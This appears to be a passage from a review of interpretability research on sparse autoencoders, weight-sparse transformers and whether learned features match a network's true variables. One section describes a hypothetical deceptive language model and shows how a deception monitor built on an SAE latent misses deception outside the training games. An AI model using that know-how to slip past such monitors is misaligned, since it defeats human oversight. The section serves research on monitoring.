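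Usefully, a subcomponent can span several attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and which researchers usually study one at a time. In this model, a single subcomponent with weights in several heads was largely responsible for its layer's attention to recent tokens, and ablating it greatly reduced that attention. The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen this behaviour because it seemed to involve few subcomponents.

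Bushnaq and colleagues call components that pass all their tests strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network so that its units are easier to find than an ordinary network's. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in their sparsest models. A network with so few connections has little scope to spread a concept over many neurons.

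Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value. A circuit is a set of nodes (individual neurons or channels) and the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect them. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

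The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Knocking out the circuits' nodes badly damaged performance on the tasks. The circuits are close to the ideal of exact units, since their variables are individual neurons and channels and one can follow every connection between them. But only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text.

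The explanation of another circuit correctly predicted new behaviour. One of the models determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, but this is only indirect evidence that those models use a similar method.

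For a network of a given size, sparser weights make predictions worse. Larger sparse networks improve on both interpretability and capability, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such networks to match the most capable models.

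Training pushed these models towards units that people can read, so finding such units in them doesn't show that ordinary dense networks have any. To connect the two kinds of network, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

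*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were interpretable on their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models. A single weight is unlikely to be the right unit in a dense model, because it can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

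### Reading a latent's role from the weights

For an ordinary language model that already has an SAE, researchers can check whether the surrounding weights use the SAE's latents. Liu and Deng (2026) tried this on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, without using any text to interpret the latents.

They compare each latent's encoder weights with the model's vectors for input tokens to list the tokens most likely to activate the latent. Next they compare its decoder direction with the weights that turn the final activation into predictions, to list the tokens the latent makes more likely. Finally, they calculate how the direction would affect the next attention layer, either by changing which tokens a given token attends to or by changing how much other tokens attend to it.

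A latent passes the token test if the top ten tokens on its list are spelled similarly, the model represents them similarly, and the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One latent in Gemma 2 9B has a list consisting almost entirely of words such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". Averaged over the layers, 24% of latents in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26% in the 9-billion-parameter model passed the test on the tokens they promote. The share was higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama, it rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last, while the share passing the test on incoming tokens showed the reverse pattern.

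The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. Because the measures have no natural cutoff, they set each threshold at the median of one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, so half the latents in that layer pass each criterion by construction. The share that passes all three would be 12.5% if the criteria were independent and 50% if they always agreed. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it changed little when they moved the thresholds.

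Interventions support the readings. When Liu and Deng ablated latents that had passed the token test, the score of the token at the top of the list changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for latents that had failed but were matched in size and active at the same place. Ablating latents identified from the weights as important for attention also changed that attention far more than ablating matched latents did. In the Gemma models, latents that failed the token test tended to have larger potential effects on attention, so a latent that fails the test may still have a function.

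But the method covers only a latent's links to tokens and to the next attention layer. It doesn't trace what the MLPs do with the latent or what happens over several layers, where much of a model's computation takes place. The controls were other latents from the same SAE, whereas Heimersheim's test used made-up directions, so the results don't show that the weights treat the SAE's directions as special. Liu and Deng show that what some latents do can be read from the weights, but the model's own variables could still lie along somewhat different directions.

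## The argument that features fitted to activations misdescribe the network

Several researchers argue that the mismatch between an SAE's latents and the network's own variables can be much worse than a slight difference in direction, bad enough to make an explanation false. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good explanation of a network predicts what the network will do on new inputs and under interventions.
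2. An explanation built from units the network doesn't use will get some of those predictions wrong.
3. Training rewards an SAE for compressing activations into a few active latents, whether or not the network uses the directions it finds.
4. So an SAE's latents can mislead people about how the network works.

The conclusion is only that features fitted to activations can misdescribe the network. An SAE might find the network's variables even though it isn't trained to, as happens in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Much of the dispute is about how often that happens in language models.

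### The animal-drawing network

Lucius Bushnaq, later the first author of the paper on adversarial parameter decomposition, illustrated the argument with an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the user's request into fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture. Nothing in these drawing layers is specific to giraffes, because a giraffe is just one setting of the fifty numbers.

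Suppose researchers train an SAE on the drawing layers while the network draws far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guessed that the SAE would learn a latent for "giraffe", another for "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, one for "fat giraffe". A list of animals needs only one active latent per picture, so the sparsity penalty favours it over a list of attributes, just as it favoured "blue egg" over "blue" and "egg" in Chan's classifier.

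If a researcher set the fifty variables by hand to describe a unicorn, the drawing layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could never produce those settings. The drawing layers apply general geometric procedures to whatever numbers they receive, so they can handle new combinations. Someone who saw this list might conclude that the network stores a large collection of animals in superposition, and would not expect this. Even if each variable could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, far more than the thousand entries in a dictionary of a thousand animals.

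Two of the variables are enough to show what goes wrong. Let the first be leg length and the second horn length, with a horse at (1, 0), a rhinoceros at (0.2, 1) and a unicorn at (1, 1). If a strength of 1 means an ordinary animal of that kind, the list of animals can still reproduce the unicorn exactly:

(1, 1) = 0.8 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.2, 1)

From this activation, the network draws a single animal with a horse's legs and a full-sized horn. But the activation decomposes into a horse latent at most of its full strength and a rhinoceros latent at full strength, which suggests two animals or a creature somewhere between them.

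Bushnaq thinks the problem is general. The variables that make an algorithm generalise well tend to combine freely, as temperature and volume do for a gas, so many of them are active at once. Sparse variables carry information about each other, so if "giraffe" is active, "elephant" almost certainly isn't. An algorithm can compress this redundancy into a few summary variables to save space, and an SAE's sparsity penalty then makes those variables harder to find.

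Nobody has built this network, and Bushnaq was guessing what an SAE would find in it. He also came to think that a real model might use both kinds of variable. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, he gave a later version of the example, an imagined language model that packs directions for a thousand animals into a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes. Circuits that recall facts about elephants read the elephant direction. A circuit that works out that furry animals could be a problem for people with allergies reads the furriness direction. Each variable in this example is a number that the network reads from a single direction.

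Even so, no dictionary's latent strengths can match all 1,050 variables, because the animals alone add up to the whole activation, and so do the attributes. Including both gives twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then a circuit that reads only the elephant direction appears to take half its input from the elephant latent and half from fifty attributes. One reader objected that an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq answered that any direction is also a bundle of neurons, and that explaining the network in attributes alone would turn one simple connection into fifty. In this version "giraffe" may be a variable of the network, which undercuts his first example. But a dictionary limited to either animals or attributes would still obscure every circuit that reads the other.

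### Structure the network ignores

The animal-drawing network at least uses everything its activations contain, but other networks may not. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, describes a network that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, the activations will trace that curve too, although no computation depends on it. Real data contain far more regularities than a finite network can learn to use. The essay concludes that understanding everything in a network's activations could be harder than understanding the network.

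Activations can also contain by-products of the network's own arithmetic. The essay's example is a set of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x², much as in Chan's conjecture about multiplication. The next layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons, w · a, where a is the list of their ten values and w is the list of weights. Moving a in any of the nine directions at right angles to w changes nothing downstream, so only the direction of w matters. But an SAE receives only a, and the recorded values of a don't single out w. One reader of the essay pointed out that the right direction is easy to find from gradients, because the gradient of w · a with respect to a is w. This requires information from the next layer, which, according to the essay, any successful method will have to use.

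In a network of realistic size, the by-products would be harder to spot. The authors imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups of ten. They expect an SAE to find many directions that seem related to some task but don't quite make sense, and that interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

### Many tasks and a limited dictionary

When Bushnaq first proposed the animal-drawing network, another participant in the discussion replied that it is a poor guide to language models. The network does the same job on every input, and fifty numbers are enough to describe that job. A language model has a huge number of tasks and works on roughly one at a time. Giving every variable of every task its own dimension would take far more dimensions than an activation has, and most of them would be wasted on impossible combinations, such as the height of the animal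 being drawn together with the mood of a Latin verb. So the model has to reuse dimensions across tasks. The variables within a task may combine freely, but they are still sparse overall because the task is rare.

An SAE with unlimited latents might give each of the thousand animals in such a model its own latent. Because its latents are limited, it may do better to learn the fifty attributes, which leaves 950 latents for other tasks. A further reply was that SAEs benefit from finding parts that combine. If activations cluster around y, z and y + z, an SAE with only two latents to spare can cover all three clusters by learning y and z.

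These replies weaken the premise that an SAE's training objective has little to do with the network's variables, since the best small set of latents may correspond exactly to those variables. But this depends on a shortage of latents, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary to reduce reconstruction error. They would need to know that a dictionary was small enough to keep the attributes but large enough to fit them.

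The Apollo authors accept that SAEs don't always learn combinations rather than single items. Suppose three items from each of two lists are present at once. If a latent for a pair is active whenever both its members are, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active latents, while a dictionary of single items needs six. A well-tuned SAE could then learn the single items. However, the network might still use the pairs because they suit its later computations, and the authors claim that one layer's activations are not enough to determine which it uses. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, they agree that this is not a conclusive argument against the whole approach.

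Another commenter there challenged the premise that units the network doesn't use lead to wrong predictions. If the network has a variable for "red" and the SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", which together cover everything red, adding up the effects of the two latents gives the effect of "red". The explanation is longer than necessary but doesn't misrepresent anything. On this view, researchers have to translate the network's computation into human terms anyway. One author replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which also contain everything the network represents, without any error. The commenter answered that people can understand "red square" but usually can't understand a neuron.

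The commenter is right about ordinary inputs, where the longer explanation gives the same answers. But this defence fails for the unicorn, because two latents can have the same effect as a variable only in the cases they cover. Researchers who intervene on a network often push it outside those cases.

### Testing SAEs on random networks

If SAEs only pick up structure in the data, they should work as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. One participant in the original discussion had tested this with two collaborators by randomising the weights of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, and training SAEs on its MLPs. Most of the latents were active on more than 10% of tokens and followed no obvious pattern, and the best ones only detected a particular token. When the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), the best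 latents detected a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". SAEs trained on the original model looked much better.

This is evidence that training contributes something to the latents. It doesn't show that the latents are the units the network uses, since an SAE could do better on trained drawing layers than on random ones and still learn latents for animals instead of attributes.

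The result was also less secure than it seemed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, both with and without replacing the embeddings, and also tested the models before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that nothing in its activations could reliably correspond to a word. A language model wrote explanations for a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, then used them to judge which highlighted tokens activated each latent.

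In the larger models, explanations of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, while the control scored close to chance. The usual measures of reconstruction were often similar too. In Pythia-70m the random networks scored lower, which fits the informal experiment. Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores separated trained from random networks, but only in one-layer networks.

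Part of the explanation may be that language is sparse to begin with, since any given word is rare. If an activation is the sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a matrix W produces a sum of equally few new directions, even if the entries of W are random:

W(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂) = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers can even make their inputs sparser, but they didn't establish which effect matters more in random language models. Earlier researchers had found that SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Chess may be different because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare.

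The latents from random networks were interpretable in a less interesting way. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, because each latent responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that detects the word "make" is easy to explain, so it scores well. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues don't claim, however, that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

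Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They first tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations in 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features from a known list of 3,200, and each SAE had the right number of latents and the right L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, found 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of them came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

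When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real data, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The activations were built to match the theory of superposition exactly, so the test supports the premise that a method can compress activations well without finding the right units. TopK's success on equally common features shows that some of the failure is due to particular designs.

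The second part of the study used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the decoder directions or the encoder weights fixed at random values. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random start. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. Their explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, and they did as well or better in a test of editing facts. With completely fixed decoder directions, explained variance fell to 58%, and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 instead of 0.72 to 0.74.

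The milder version is not very random. A direction that has moved 37 degrees can have an overlap of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its original one, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so these SAEs could still learn a lot. The completely fixed directions are a fairer comparison, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

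Korznikov and colleagues' editing score still matters because commenters on the Apollo essay had proposed interventions as a way to distinguish the network's features from the data's. They argued that if changing a direction has the expected effect on the output, the network must be using that direction. In the editing test, a learned mask selects latents to copy from one word to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for instance, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The mask can select many latents at once, so they may produce the right change together even if none of them is a variable of the network. An intervention with no effect is good evidence against a feature, but a successful edit with a group of latents is weak evidence about any one of them. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers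 evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### A latent for strategic deception

Heimersheim's concern about deception monitors is based on a hypothetical case in which a language model has no variable for deception. Its deceptive moves come from a broader variable, perhaps one for power dynamics, together with some others. Researchers train an SAE on the model while it plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. Because the examples in these two games happen to cluster in one direction, the researchers find a latent that seems to stand for strategic deception. If they use the latent as a monitor, they will miss deception that arises from the same broader variable in other settings.

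Suppose the layer has one entry for power dynamics and one for military rivalry. Deception in the games gives the activation (1, 1), so the SAE learns the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the latent's strength is 1.41. Deception in a salary negotiation gives the activation (1, 0), and the latent's strength is 0.71. A monitor that alerts when the latent's strength reaches 1 catches the deception in the games but misses it in the negotiation, although the power dynamics entry is 1 in both.

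Monitoring the power-dynamics variable alone wouldn't solve the problem, since it would presumably also be active in many honest negotiations. But Heimersheim argues that researchers who knew which variables lead to deception could choose a combination that works in more settings. Training the SAE on more varied text might also help, because a limited dictionary uses fewer features if it learns a variable that matters in many settings once instead of splitting it up by setting. But this works only if the text includes the relevant settings, and the researchers may not know which those are.

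### Knowledge without a direction

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith objects that a list of directions may never be complete, even if an SAE finds only directions that the network uses. He accepts that there is now considerable evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, but he considers the strong version, that all or nearly all features are directions, much more speculative. Finding many features that are directions does little to support the strong version, because researchers who look for directions will mostly find features of that kind.

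Even a complete list of directions would be readable only if each direction had a single meaning, and Smith doubts that meanings divide up so neatly. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't clear which a network should represent. A latent's role may also vary with context. When he studied how small language models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested that many of them had a more specific role.

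Some variables may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step a certain number of times needs a counter, which is a real variable but matches nothing in the program's input or output. Nobody could label it from the texts that activate it without understanding the procedure it belongs to. Smith concedes that a language model may not contain such counters within a single pass through its layers, but says that ruling them out would be a very strong claim. If they exist, some of the network's true variables would get failing scores on the usual measures of interpretability.

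His deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly without having such a part. A chess player may well have an explicit mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on that board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every choice required consulting another representation, the player would never move, so at some point the player must simply be disposed to act in a certain way.

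AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may prefer one move to another because of the results of a very long search. Some variable presumably records its decision, but there may be no place in the system that records the reasons for it. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. The example shows only that a system can act on knowledge that no part of it represents, but that is enough to make the strong version an assumption that needs evidence. It also shows why finding a direction may leave much unexplained. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent shows how their network stores the fact that a text is in Arabic, but not whether the network recognises Arabic by its letters or by something subtler, such as its grammar.

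One reader replied that existing methods cannot distinguish a network that violates the strong version from one that satisfies it with features nobody can interpret. This objection weakens any claim to have refuted the strong version but gives no reason to believe that version. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear function in the network but didn't break down into single directions would be evidence against the strong version, and he pointed to the circular features that Engels and colleagues reported. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright. He still considers SAEs useful for exploring a network, as long as nobody expects them to find its true variables.

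## Whether the features of a dictionary are unique and indivisible

Training a second SAE on the same activations, with a different random start or a larger dictionary, often produces different latents. If the latents were the network's own variables, the second SAE should find them again. The latents can differ because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, or because training misses the right dictionary even when there is only one.

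### Why several dictionaries can fit

Two features that always occur together in the same proportion can't be separated. Suppose a network represents trees by the direction (1, 0) and sidewalks by (0, 1), but the two are equally prominent in every text it processes. The activations then all lie on one diagonal line, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). A single latent along that line reconstructs them perfectly, and more sparsely than the two true directions. Infinitely many other pairs of directions on either side of the line would also reconstruct them.

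Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the scene. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. They then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, and separate words for trees and sidewalks would have been no more trouble. When inputs vary, a sparse description therefore tends to use the separate parts.

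But not every kind of variety is enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any object with two of them active. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations even though colour and shape vary independently, just as it favoured "blue egg" over "blue" and "egg".

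The size of the dictionary also matters here, because an SAE with six latents cannot give each of the nine combinations its own latent. With ten colours and ten shapes, the choice would be between 20 latents and 100. Both dictionaries fit the activations perfectly, so which is better depends on whether one wants fewer latents in total or fewer active on each input.

### When there is only one solution

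Sparse coding, the problem an SAE tries to solve, is identifiable if the activations determine the dictionary, apart from the order of its directions. Peng and colleagues prove a result of this kind under three conditions:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a list of M.
- No combination of 2K or fewer directions cancels out or comes close to it. Otherwise, two different sets of K features could produce the same activation.
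- Every group of K features occurs together, without any others, in proportions so varied that the activations don't all lie on a few lines or planes within the space those K directions span.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active features than the true dictionary. A dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them on some activation, twice as many as the true dictionary ever needs.

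The three arrows on the clock face do not meet the conditions for uniqueness if K is 2, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The coloured shapes do not meet them either, because the conditions require every pair of features to occur together, and red and blue never do. This is why nine latents can describe the objects with only one active at a time.

Language models are unlikely to meet the conditions either. With only 1,000 features and a K of 20, there would be more than 10⁴¹ groups of features, and many of them are impossible because, for example, a token can't be both "lion" and "tiger". SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and nobody knows M or K for a language model, so researchers choose the dictionary size and L0 themselves. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that such features exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one could take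 it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

They also prove that a dictionary that is too short and only roughly accurate can still recover some of the true features, starting with the most common. This requires suitable sparsity and data that includes, for every pair of features, inputs where each is active without the other. The dictionary's reconstruction error must also be within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible, which they assume SAE training can achieve.

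Even then, training may not find the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from a true list of features. When all the features were equally common, only TopK SAEs recovered the list. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions. BatchTopK, one of the designs that failed, limits only the average number over a batch.

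In the long-tailed setting, the rarest features were active about three times in a million and the most common about 6% of the time. Even TopK found fewer than half of the features, although the SAEs had enough latents for all of them. The SAEs found mainly the most common features, which fits the theory of Peng and colleagues.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE it split into three latents: one responded to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded plain text.

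In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs that fit both. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a latent for words that start with L alongside one for the token "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "starts with L" and (0, 1) for everything else about lions, so that "lion" produces (1, 1). Separate latents for the two would have a total strength of 2. A "lion" latent that points along (0.71, 0.71) covers both with a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty, and the "starts with L" latent is no longer needed for that word.

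After a clean split, a researcher can recover the broad feature by adding up the narrow ones. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks like a detector for words that start with L. Anyone who relies on that label will miss the L words on which the latent doesn't fire.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible members. They consider a latent divisible if a few directions from another list roughly add up to it. Engels and colleagues define indivisibility differently, so that every single latent counts as indivisible.

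To test for completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a technique they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two SAEs for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the direction in a smaller one that overlapped with it most, where an overlap of 1 means the directions are identical.

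The researchers added GPT-2 latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Latents with no counterpart above 0.7 similarity usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they must have carried information that it lacked. Latents with a counterpart above 0.7 usually made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice, so the researchers replaced the counterparts with these latents instead. By alternating additions and replacements, they converted an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288, and both steps reduced the error on average.

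The larger SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 latents. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure", which had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the closest directions in the smaller SAE. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than otherwise, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So some of a small SAE's reconstruction error comes from features it lacks, and the rest from features it represents imprecisely or too coarsely.

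A meta-SAE tests whether an SAE's latents are indivisible. It is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on activations. One meta-SAE with 2,304 latents was trained on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE, and it used about four of its latents to rebuild each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. In a test with 1,000 latents, a language model was given only the descriptions of the parts and had to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

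The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. This is expected if large dictionaries contain combinations of the latents in small ones, as in the nine-latent list of coloured shapes.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts it found for Einstein, such as science, fame and Germany, fit Max Planck equally well, and what distinguishes Einstein may lie in the unexplained 45%. Showing that a direction is a sum of others also doesn't prove that the network uses the parts as its units. In Bushnaq's imagined language model, the elephant direction was made up of attributes, yet some circuits used it as a single variable. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits a given task.

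Peng and colleagues offer evidence that larger dictionaries preserve more than these results suggest. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE they tried. Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary has room for both it and the narrow ones. They tested this on word prefixes, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, one of the two largest SAE sizes recovered the features best, and in some cases a broad feature became harder to find and then reappeared as the dictionary grew.

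They also compared SAEs trained on five different collections of text. Any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, mostly gave no shared directions and never more than 15%. This makes it less likely that SAE latents are accidents of one dataset. However, an embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer uses it. The experiments can therefore show that a dictionary is stable, but not whether a network computes with it.

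### Starting again from a different random seed

The most direct test of uniqueness is to repeat the training and change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with the same data in the same order. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

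SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Some of the latents that didn't reappear were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's explanation of it scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of just 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters, often in foreign words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of what the model truly uses.

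Low overlap between runs could mean that each run finds a different part of one very long list of features, which researchers could collect by pooling many runs. It could also mean that the runs describe the same part of activation space with different axes, in which case pooling would only add more axes. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one run. That share was falling slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

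Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that separate training runs can learn different axes. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The overlap was higher than for Llama, but the dictionaries were an eighth of the size and the researchers matched only the decoder directions.

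Switching off stable latents affected both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than switching off unstable ones, even though the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often represented phrases or broader meanings.

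Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they spanned similar regions of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether overlapping features could produce this pattern. They built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from any random start. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched their true features poorly, because different runs divided the plane differently.

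This shows that crowded planes can cause seed dependence, but the researchers say it doesn't prove that they cause all of it in language models. Real unstable latents also spanned a region much bigger than a plane. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable latents.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some of the instability to a few extremely large activation values, which dominate the direction along which the activations vary most. Independently trained SAEs all reconstruct the component along that direction, but with different latents.

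Stability across seeds can also detect a failure that explanation scores miss. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks could get explanation scores about as high as those of latents from trained networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the latents could get high explanation scores, but few were stable across seeds.

### Making the runs agree

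Longer training helps only up to a point. The unstable share in the GPT-2 experiment levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE has a larger effect, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared several on the same layer:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
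| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

The ReLU design's consistency comes with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, is more consistent than TopK at the same explained variance, though with more latents active.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After a little further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The extra training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

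Other researchers change how the dictionary is trained. Thomas Fel and colleagues tie its directions to typical examples in the data. Seonglae Cho and colleagues train on text that the model has generated, since other text may differ from the model's training data. Sophie Wang and colleagues put the latents in order and train the dictionary so that initial segments of increasing length each reconstruct the activation.

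These methods make dictionaries more consistent, but two runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. They suspect this is why other researchers found good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers. In the eggs-and-cubes example, every successful run would find the same four class latents, although the next layer reads colour and shape.

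### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs to show that the usual tests provide little evidence about whether an SAE has found the right directions. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
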